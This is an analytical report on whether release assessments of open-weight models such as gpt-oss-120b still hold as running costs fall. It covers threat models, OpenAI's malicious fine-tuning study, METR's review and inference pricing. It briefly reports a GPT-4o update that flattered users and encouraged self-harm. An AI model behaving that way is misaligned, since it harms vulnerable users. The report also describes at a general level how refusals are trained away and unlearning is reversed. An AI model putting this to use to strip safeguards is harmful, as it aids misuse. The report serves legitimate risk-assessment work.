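# Reassessing the risks of released open-weight AI models as they become cheaper to run

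## What a release assessment claims and why running cost matters to it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy, modify and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network affect one another, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful output. The larger of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion parameters, which take up about 61 gibibytes of storage (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source". It puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research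 Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer usually examines the dangers. Its release assessment is the judgement that the risks of release are acceptable. Nobody can undo publication, but the cost of running the model keeps changing for years afterwards. A model that few people can afford to run at scale one year may be affordable to many more the next, and the judgement may then no longer hold.

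### Tokens, inference and running cost

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They produce an answer one token at a time, and each new token requires a pass through the network (in gpt-oss-120b, a pass uses 5.1 billion of the parameters), so the cost grows with the length and number of answers. Companies that host models for others usually charge per million tokens. Someone who runs a model on rented or owned hardware pays for the processors instead, so the cost per token depends on how many tokens those processors produce.

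Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Loading it at 8 bits per parameter takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers and electricity. At its original 16 bits, with room for the longest texts it can handle, it needs twelve processors, which cost about $300,000. *Beyond Release* therefore distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it, since the weights may be free to download but useless to most people who download them.

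Running cost is the cost of getting a given amount of output from one fixed model. It differs from the price of a given level of ability, which can fall when someone publishes a better small model, even if the old model's running cost stays the same.

### What the developer decides before release

A release assessment should begin with a threat model, which sets out the assumptions about who would misuse the model, how, and with what skill, money and time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how twelve developers' safety policies describe attackers. One of the more specific policies, from the developer Magic, describes an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and $1 million of computing. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining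 these terms. Four of the twelve don't describe an attacker.

The developer then tests what the model can do in dangerous fields, chiefly biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. With a closed model, it can count on its safeguards, which are training or filters meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. With an open-weight model, it has to assume that somebody will remove them, so the Singapore document calls for worst-case assessment under malicious fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b by simulating a skilled adversary with a seven-figure computing budget.

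A release assessment can lead to a limited or gradual release as well as a plain yes or no. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends staged release or vetted access where the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, and suspension where a model crosses a red line. It cites the release of GLM-5.3, which was available first to vetted security partners and then more widely through a hosted service. The full weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete.

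A release assessment makes a conditional claim. It says roughly that, given attackers of a certain kind with certain means, the model in the worst form they could plausibly give it adds no more risk than the developer is willing to accept. If the attackers' means grow, the claim may no longer hold, even though the model's parameters are the same. Tse and colleagues accept this principle, writing that changes in a model's deployment environment can significantly alter its risk even when its capabilities stay the same. Yet their list of changes that should prompt a developer to test again includes training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, and the mode of release, but not the cost of running the model.

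### What changes once the weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper appeared. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and share it.

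The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see by default how people use it, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The weights may run on a personal computer, on a rented cloud machine or at a specialised hosting service, whereas a company that serves a closed model receives every request and can ban the accounts that abuse it. Developers can arrange some monitoring with specialised hosts, which know which models they run, but not with the owners of private machines. If a developer fixes a problem in the model, the fix reaches only the users who choose to install the new version.

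Safeguards hold up worst, because users can run a model without its external filters and can train away the protections built into its weights. Wallace and colleagues used further training to bring gpt-oss-120b's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while maintaining its scores on a general science test. "Unlearning" methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. Misusers don't all have to do this work themselves, because a capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy, or derivative, for ordinary users to download and run as it is.

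Every user has to pay to run a model each time, whereas removing its safeguards is a one-off expense that somebody else may already have paid. Once refusals and account bans are gone, much of what still hinders misuse is what Kapoor and colleagues call functional barriers, including the need for expertise and affordable computing, neither of which the developer controls. Solaiman and colleagues also say that the cost of large or high-quality outputs can deter malicious users. Tse and colleagues judge that, for the largest open-weight models, this kind of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing and skill. That judgement would need revising if serving became cheap.

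### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step procedure to assess it. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that existed without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could counter it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

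In their two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let people with no expertise produce pictures of a particular person, and many of those models run on a phone or a laptop. In the sixth step of the procedure, they write that forecasts of how far inference costs will fall "would influence assessments of misuse efficacy and scalability". The idea that cost belongs in the assessment therefore dates back to at least February 2024, well before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b.

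Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. A developer that looks only at marginal risk can miss a rise in the total, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten successive releases makes some harm 5 percent more likely than it was just before, each increase looks tolerable, but after the tenth release the harm is 63 percent more likely than at the start.

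Lower running costs can open the same gap. Cheaper processors reduce the cost of running every comparable model, so gpt-oss-120b may add no more risk relative to the alternatives than before, even though people can afford more misuse overall. A saving specific to one model can raise that model's marginal risk as well. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI considered both kinds of risk. It asked whether adversaries could bring the model up to the company's "High" capability threshold and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology, and it answered no to both. Anyone who reassesses the release has to specify which of those answers is in doubt.

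### The argument for looking again

The case for re-examining a released model because it has become cheaper to run has four steps:

1. The original assessment assumed something about who could run the model and how much.
2. Running that same model has since become cheaper.
3. The change is large enough to alter the risk.
4. Looking again would lead to something useful.

All four have to hold, and each can fail for its own reasons, so each needs separate evidence. For example, a developer may have tested against an expert with a very large budget. That attacker could always afford to run the model, so a lower price doesn't change the worst they could do, though it may let more people attempt the same thing. A reported fall in prices may also apply only to newer models, leaving the old one nearly as expensive to run as before.

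Even a steep fall in the cost of tokens may not matter if that cost was never the obstacle to misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, in which case cheaper text would make an attack little easier. Cheaper tokens are more likely to matter for fraud that relies on large numbers of individually written messages, since the fraudster pays for every message.

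Another objection is that a finding of increased risk comes too late, because the weights have already been released. Tse and colleagues reply that when a released model turns out to be unacceptable, mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem. Hosting sites can remove harmful derivatives, and Bengio and colleagues list measures that work whatever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The cost figures alone don't show how much a reassessment would add to work that people ought to be doing anyway.

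### Savings that keep the model and savings that change it

Some ways of cutting running cost let people use a model more without changing its answers. Cheaper processor rental is the clearest example. Improvements in serving, the software and hardware that run a model for its users, often have the same effect. One common technique stores intermediate results for text already processed, so the system does not have to recompute them for every new token.

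In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The exact form of this method leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Suppose the large model gives some token probability *p* at a certain point in the text and the small model gives it *q*. If the small model drafts that token, the system keeps it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, the system draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*). The token therefore appears with total probability min(*p*, *q*) + max(0, *p* − *q*), which always equals *p*. Looser checking rules can save more, but they lose this guarantee.

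After this kind of saving, the original capability tests still describe the model, and only the assumption about quantity goes out of date. When the cost halves, the same budget buys twice as many answers. Cheaper tokens can also lead to better answers, because more people can afford longer reasoning. Users can set gpt-oss-120b to reason briefly or at length, and OpenAI reports that it scored 50.4 percent at the lowest setting and 92.5 percent at the highest on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without tools. OpenAI's adversarial tests used the highest setting, so they already account for the gain from longer reasoning.

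Other ways of cutting running costs produce a different model. Quantization stores the numbers in fewer bits, distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and pruning deletes some of the weights. These methods can make a model available to far more users than cheaper processors do. Solaiman and colleagues contrast DeepSeek v3, which needs eight high-end processors, with a small distilled version of its sister model R1 that runs on a personal computer. They also warn that compression can reduce performance. A derivative poses less risk than the original if it has lost dangerous abilities, but may pose more if it has kept them and no longer refuses harmful requests. Tse and colleagues include quantization, distillation and pruning among the changes that safeguards should survive, and find that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of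 such changes. Tests of the original model do not show whether a derivative has lost its dangerous abilities or only its refusals.

Whether a compressed model counts as a new model depends on what the developer released and tested. OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights at 4.25 bits each, which lets the model fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor. That quantization is part of the published model, but further compression by other people makes a new one.

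## Finding the cost assumptions in a release assessment

The first step in checking whether a release assessment still holds is to find what it assumed about cost. In OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss-120b, those assumptions appear in the threat model, the hardware requirements, the tests' scoring rules, the choice of comparison models and the list of limitations. No single passage lists them all, so a reader has to go through the argument claim by claim.

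For each claim that supports the release, the reader can ask whether it would still be true if computing cost a tenth as much. "The altered model scores below expert biologists" would probably still be true, but "Few attackers could afford the hardware" might not be. The reader can then record the doubtful claims in a register, which lists each assumption and what would call it into question.

A reassessor can mark each entry as stated, implied or missing. A stated assumption names a budget, a machine or a level of resources. An implied assumption is one that a conclusion depends on, but with no cost figure given. For example, a developer that counts how often an attack works within 12 tries has assumed something about how many tries attackers make. A missing assumption is one that the argument needs but the developer never made, such as an estimate of how many people can run the model. The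 reassessor can check a stated assumption against current prices, but has to produce their own estimate for a missing one, both for the release date and for today.

### The attacker OpenAI simulated

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who carried out OpenAI's study, object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will alter. An assessment based on refusals also doesn't model an attacker, so it includes nothing about an attacker's budget.

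The paper's threat model describes an attacker with technical expertise, data on dangerous subjects and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The attacker's computing budget is "e.g. 7 figures USD in GPU hours", which means $1 million to just under $10 million. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same attacker's budget only as "a large budget of compute".

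Wallace and colleagues also assume that the attacker lacks the expertise and computing to train a comparable model from scratch. This assumption depends partly on price too. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which some seven-figure budgets would cover. This figure excludes failed experiments, data and staff, so expertise is probably the larger obstacle. Cheaper processors would still weaken the assumption about computing, although an attacker who could train a comparable model would need gpt-oss-120b less.

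OpenAI then took the attacker's role, using its internal training tools. One stage of training removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals. For biology, Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to search the web while reasoning. The training material included public biology questions, OpenAI's internal data, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors for gpt-oss-120b to find. They added these protocols because, in early experiments, the model had lagged furthest behind human experts at debugging.

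For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits deliberately vulnerable software to recover a hidden string. OpenAI gave the model a web browser and a terminal with standard attack tools, and blocked the sites that carried solutions.

### What the tests found

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. If the altered gpt-oss-120b could not outperform o3, it was presumably below the threshold too.

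On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model scored one point above o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge and below o3 on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3. OpenAI's own tests therefore support the finding that the altered model stayed below o3 better than SecureBio's do. Neither model reached the expert baselines of 54 percent and 36.4 percent on the two tests of troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

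The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts the new score 3 percentage points below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Removing the model's refusals didn't improve its results because the original model had never refused these tasks.

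Wallace and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get better results by running the model more. In biology they used majority voting, in which several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently and the most common answer counts. Adding copies did not raise the score on the tacit-knowledge test. Voting can correct occasional slips but not consistent errors. If the model picks the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the wrong answer will nearly always win with enough votes, no matter how little each vote costs.

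That result covers one method on one test. Wallace and colleagues name other methods that might raise performance, such as having a second language model choose the best of many answers or dividing a task among several agents. In cybersecurity, they let the model propose several next steps and pick the best, but neither this nor the other methods they tried improved performance by more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent success on the professional set.

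The cybersecurity scores implicitly depend on an assumed number of attempts. OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported "pass@12", the chance of solving it at least once in 12 tries. Twelve is a reasonable number for comparing models, but an attacker can keep trying, and has more reason to do so as each try gets cheaper.

### What the comparison with other open models left out

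To judge marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added the last two when they came out during the assessment. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do.

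The comparison favored gpt-oss-120b, which makes the conclusion more conservative. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models for harm or give them the same tools, so they probably understated what an attacker could get from those models. A rival that still matched gpt-oss-120b was at least as capable.

However, models with equal scores can cost different amounts to run. DeepSeek R1 needs eight high-end processors, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one. Many more people may therefore be able to run one model than another with the same biology score.

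Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their limitations, where they write that they treated evaluation scores as the only factor in marginal risk and that others, "such as ease of fine-tuning/inference", might set models apart. Treating scores as the only factor is the most important cost assumption in the study, and it is easy to miss because it takes up half a sentence near the end. It was already questionable on the day of release, before any price had fallen. A reassessment of gpt-oss-120b would have to add the comparison of running costs that the original lacked.

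### What METR asked for

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods before the release. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its review covered the fine-tuning method and the tests, but not whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an unpublished draft.

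METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency. Two of the six bear directly on cost.

One recommendation was to plot performance against the amount of inference computing, for both biology and cybersecurity. Such a plot would be the most useful evidence for a later reassessment, because it gives some idea of how much a larger budget would improve performance. METR counts one evaluation for which OpenAI supplied it, the majority-voting result in biology. OpenAI lists plots for both fields, and the published study includes curves of success against number of attempts on the capture-the-flag challenges. The evidence on extra computing is thinnest for ProtocolQA, one of the two protocol-troubleshooting tests, which has no such curve. ProtocolQA did the most to keep o3 below the threshold, and METR considered it especially important because o3 had already passed the expert baseline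 on the other three biology evaluations OpenAI was then using.

The other recommendation was to clarify what computing, expertise and data OpenAI assumed for low-resource actors. METR regards this as done and points to the threat model in the published study. Yet that threat model describes an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which is too large for a low-resource actor. In the summary of its response, OpenAI says that it clarified the assumptions, "with future cost estimates flagged for follow-up". So OpenAI had recognised by August 2025 that somebody would need to estimate these costs later.

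Low-resource actors matter because OpenAI considers a model to have High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice could not carry out the fine-tuning in OpenAI's study, and Wallace and colleagues say a novice probably could not even assemble some of the data. But a novice could run a copy that a skilled team had altered and published. In that case, the seven-figure budget applies to the team that prepares the model, and the assessment gives no budget for the people who use it.

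METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's response to its recommendation about the threshold. It had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. This makes reassessment harder, because an outsider who finds that cheaper inference raises the model's score by a few points can't tell whether the increase would have changed OpenAI's decision.

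### One rich attacker and many poorer ones

Assuming a rich attacker is a sensible way to find out how dangerous a model can become, and it makes the answer less sensitive to falling prices. Suppose an attacker has a budget *B* and computing costs *p* per unit, so *B* buys *B*/*p* units. Let *V*(*x*) be the greatest capability that anyone can get out of the model with *x* units. OpenAI's tests give an estimate of *V*(*B*/*p*) at August 2025 prices. If the price halves, the greatest capability within the same budget rises by *V*(2*B*/*p*) − *V*(*B*/*p*), which is close to zero if extra computing has stopped helping.

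Majority voting had stopped helping in biology, and extra computing had brought only small gains in cybersecurity, except when it was used for repeated attempts. Cheaper inference would therefore hardly change what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could achieve by those methods. The bound is less reliable if attackers use methods that OpenAI did not try or if training becomes cheaper. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the threat model allows, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. As processors get cheaper, a seven-figure budget covers more of that retraining.

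The number of people who can afford an attack can grow a lot when *p* falls, even if *V* stays flat. An attack that takes *x* units of computing requires a budget of at least *px*, so more people can afford it as *p* falls. A test with one simulated attacker can't measure this growth. OpenAI could have been right about the worst that a well-funded team could do with gpt-oss-120b without knowing how many people could do something less ambitious with it.

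Some risk assessments depend on there being few attackers. In their framework, for example, Tse and colleagues accept that repurposing an open-weight model for harm takes less effort where deployment is cheap, but they expect the cost of the largest models to confine their misuse mainly to well-resourced actors.

The exception was reasonable for models that need a rack of high-end processors, but it can stop applying. Users with few resources can download a copy that someone else has already altered, so the remaining barrier is running it. A hosting company that charges by the token can run it for them, if it is willing to host the altered copy, and they then need neither the hardware nor the skill. Compression can also let people run a model on a single processor they own.

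For gpt-oss-120b, the exception was weak from the start. One suitable processor costs roughly $25,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues used, which a small business or a determined individual could pay, and renting one for a few hours costs far less. A developer that relied on the exception for a larger model should write down when it would stop applying, for instance when a copy with most of the original's ability fits on one processor, so that someone has a reason to notice when that happens.

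Tse and colleagues use another premise that depends on price, which is that a model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". When an alternative becomes cheaper to run, the marginal risk of the model under review falls, so a reassessor needs current prices for the alternatives as well as for the model.

### How often there is an assessment to revisit

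OpenAI's study is incomplete on cost, but it is detailed enough for readers to find the gaps. Most open-weight releases come with much less detail. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research institute, reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, they judged each family against four standards for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4), meaning evaluation suited to the particular risks of open weights, which methods designed for closed models do not cover. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

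This fits the observation in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that developers rarely assess their models under malicious fine-tuning. Some may have run unpublished tests, but outsiders can't re-examine those. For most models, then, a reassessor would have no earlier assessment of this kind to work from, and would have to choose a threat model, test an altered copy and reconstruct what the model cost to run when it came out.

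Doing this for every model would be a lot of work. Casper and colleagues note that there are thousands of open-weight models and that tampering tests are especially demanding because fine-tuning takes so much computing. Cheaper computing lowers the evaluator's costs as well as the attacker's, but it would still make sense to start with the most capable models and those whose developers relied on high running costs as a reason for release.

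### A register for gpt-oss-120b

The register below lists the main cost assumptions behind the release of gpt-oss-120b. EU rules require some developers to make a similar list of the conditions that would undo their justification for going ahead. Several entries depend on how far the cost of running this model has fallen since August 2025, so that is the first thing to measure.

| Assumption | Type | What would call it into question |
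|---|---|---|
| The most capable attacker has a seven-figure computing budget. | Stated | The same budget buys enough extra training to raise the altered model's scores. |
| That attacker cannot train a comparable model from scratch. | Stated | Computing and know-how for training become much cheaper. |
| The model needs one 80-gigabyte processor. | Stated | A compressed copy runs on ordinary consumer hardware and keeps its abilities. |
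| Spending more on inference does not improve biology answers. | Stated, from majority voting on one test | Another method, such as a model that selects the best of many answers, raises scores on protocol troubleshooting. |
| Twelve attempts are enough to describe cyber capability. | Implied | Attackers can afford many more attempts and can tell which ones succeeded. |
| Open models with similar scores pose similar risks. | Implied | gpt-oss-120b costs much less to run than rivals of equal ability. |
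| Low-resource users cannot do much harm with a copy that someone else has altered. | Implied | Novices can run such a copy cheaply and get meaningful help from it. |
| A certain number of people can run the model at a harmful scale. | Missing | Nobody can say until someone estimates the number for August 2025 and for today. |
| Each answer or attempted attack costs a certain amount. | Missing | Nobody can say until someone works out the cost at release and compares it with current prices. |

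## Measuring how much cheaper the same model has become to run

Several assumptions behind the release of gpt-oss-120b depend on how much cheaper it has become to run since August 2025. Most published figures for falling AI prices track the capability price, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance, so they don't show how much the cost of running this particular model has changed.

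The price of a given level of performance can fall much faster than the price of running a particular model. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, lists the cheapest models that could match the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The price of that performance fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 by December 2024, a factor of about 310. But the $0.12 was the price of Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, and GPT-4 itself had not become 310 times cheaper to run. The same records show much smaller price drops for the individual models they follow over time. GPT-3 went from $60 to $20 in ten months, and Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, went from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024.

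The capability price is still useful in a reassessment because it shows what the alternatives cost, but it doesn't measure how many more people can now afford to run the older model.

### What the capability-price studies measured

Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks as thresholds. For each threshold, it fitted a trend to the successive record-low prices of models that reached it. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the threshold. For GPT-4's score on the science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, which runs to early 2025, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would continue.

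A group at MIT reached a lower figure by pricing whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, recovered old prices from Internet Archive copies of a price-comparison site, covering April 2024 to October 2025. They took the cheapest host for each model and multiplied its prices by the number of tokens the model had used to complete the benchmark. For the science questions this gave them 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted the equation

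log(price of a benchmark run) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × *t*

where *t* is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the price trend for a constant score. A value of −1.61 means a fivefold fall each year, and −2.30 means a tenfold fall.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of models offering the best combinations of price and score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. When they included all models, the fall was smaller by nearly a factor of two. They also analyzed open-weight models alone, because anyone can host such a model and competition should keep its price near its cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found a remaining factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. They had too little data on software engineering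 to rule out the possibility of no progress.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers by price. The cheapest tier had a price half-life of 1.10 years and the middle tier 1.55 years. The flagship tier (models costing more than $5 per million input tokens) showed no clear decline. Its fitted half-life was 3.59 years, but the trend explained only 3 percent of the variation among its 12 prices.

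### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reached different estimates partly because Epoch AI tracked the price per token and the MIT group tracked the price per answer. A reasoning model may cost less per token than an older model but write many more tokens before answering, so the price per token can fall faster than the price per answer. The MIT group's data also starts later, so it leaves out the rapid price cuts of the market's first years, and it covers almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

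How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. In the MIT data, the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. A new top score is expensive at first because few companies can offer it, and the price drops quickly once others catch up. Some of that drop comes from lower profit margins, which don't make the models cheaper to run.

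Du's half-lives are hard to compare with either study because the fitted trend doesn't hold performance constant. A half-life of 1.10 years means that prices fall by a factor of only 1.9 a year, but the models in the tier also got better. Du also sorts models by price, so if a flagship model's successor costs $4, the successor is left out of the flagship tier and the tier's trend doesn't include the price drop. The sorting is also inconsistent, since Du names GPT-4 as a flagship model and then uses its $30 price as the start of the middle tier's decline. The flagship result is therefore weak evidence that powerful models have stopped getting cheaper.

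Other evidence suggests that prices flattened or rose. Du's index of productivity, which compares quality with price, quadrupled during 2024 but grew by only 3.5 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, reports that Google's prices were tripling each year and that OpenAI's flagship had become more expensive after a period of cuts. Anthropic's prices held steady or fell. Tunguz thinks companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want customers, and raise them when cash is tight. These figures follow each company's newest model, so they describe what buyers of the latest AI pay. A higher price for Gemini doesn't directly change the cost of running a copy of gpt-oss-120b.

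In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues separated two reasons a capability price can fall. Developers can reach the same score with a model that uses fewer parameters per token, or hosts can run each parameter more cheaply. Only the second helps someone who already has a particular model.

### Why the same model gets cheaper

Whether an operator rents its chips or owns them, the cost of a token follows from a division:

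cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a chip ÷ millions of tokens it handles per hour

*gpt-oss 120B — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, applies this to the worked example. The firm put the hourly cost of an H100 at $1.17 in July 2026 for a very large cloud company that owns its chips. At one test setting, gpt-oss-120b cost $0.124 per million tokens on that chip, which implies that each chip processed about 2,600 tokens per second, counting both prompts and answers. The cost per token falls when chips get cheaper or when the same chip processes more tokens per second.

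Memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can generate tokens. To produce one token, the chip has to read every parameter that the token uses, which for gpt-oss-120b is about 3 gigabytes. An H100 reads roughly 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a single user can get at most about 1,100 tokens a second. Its calculating units could handle around 100,000 tokens a second, so with one user they are idle nearly all the time.

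Batching uses that idle capacity. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to the tokens of many users. The saving is a little smaller for gpt-oss-120b because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends different tokens through different blocks of parameters, so a larger batch has to read more blocks. Even so, a batch of 1,000 tokens requires reading at most the whole model, which is about 65 gigabytes, or roughly 20 times the data read for a single token.

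Larger batches lower the cost per token but slow down each user. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) compares the choice to running a bus or a Ferrari, which may cost similar amounts to own but carry very different numbers of passengers. In SemiAnalysis's figures, gpt-oss-120b on an H100 cost $0.124 per million tokens when each user received 117 tokens a second, and $0.439 at 216 tokens a second. Comparisons of cost over time therefore have to hold speed constant. People who generate text in bulk seldom need it quickly, so they can pay the lower price.

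#### Memory for long texts and repeated prompts

A server keeps its intermediate results for earlier text in a key-value cache, which grows with the text and takes up memory that could serve other users' requests. Based on the dimensions OpenAI published for gpt-oss-120b, the cache for a text of the maximum length, 131,072 tokens, takes up about 5 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. On an 80-gigabyte chip, the model's weights leave room for only about three such caches.

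Better memory management lets a chip handle more requests at once. Serving programs can assign cache memory in small blocks as a text grows, instead of reserving enough at the start for the longest possible answer. *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell*, from the project behind the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, also describes storing the cache at 8 bits per number, which doubles the number of texts that fit. This lower precision can slightly change the answers even though the weights stay the same, so a reassessor should not assume that every serving improvement preserves the model's behaviour.

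When many requests begin with the same text, the server can compute the cache for that text once and reuse it. Users who send thousands of requests with the same long instructions save the most. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosts, and its price list for November 2026, *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b*, includes one host that charged $0.03 per million input tokens and half that for tokens already in its cache. About 45 percent of that host's input tokens came from the cache, so its customers paid an average of $0.023 per million. Chen and colleagues tested with random text to prevent reuse, so their results overstate the cost of repetitive work.

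#### More chips and newer chips

Splitting a model across several chips gives each chip fewer parameters to read and leaves more room for the cache. Each chip can take part of every layer or some of the expert blocks. Both methods require the chips to exchange results, so fast connections are important. An operator can also use different chips for the two stages of inference, reading the prompt and writing the answer. Reading involves a lot of arithmetic, while writing depends more on memory, and the two stages interfere with each other when they share a chip.

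Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 newer chips in a single rack. SemiAnalysis puts each chip at $1.86 an hour, about 60 percent more than an H100, yet gpt-oss-120b costs much less to run on it:

| Tokens per second for each user | H100, per million tokens | GB200 NVL72, per million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | $0.124 | $0.027 | 4.6 |
| 166 | $0.236 | $0.031 | 7.6 |
| 216 | $0.439 | $0.061 | 7.2 |

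SemiAnalysis warns that its figures for set-ups that run the two stages of inference on separate chips are not strictly comparable with its other figures, because it divides the cost of these set-ups by only some of their chips. If the GB200 figures come from such set-ups, the true ratios are smaller.

The ratios are much larger than the general trend in hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. It barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. gpt-oss-120b gains more than the average model because most of its weights are 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips can calculate with directly. Du attributes almost none of the fall in token prices to hardware, which is hard to reconcile with measurements of the same model on old and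 new chips.

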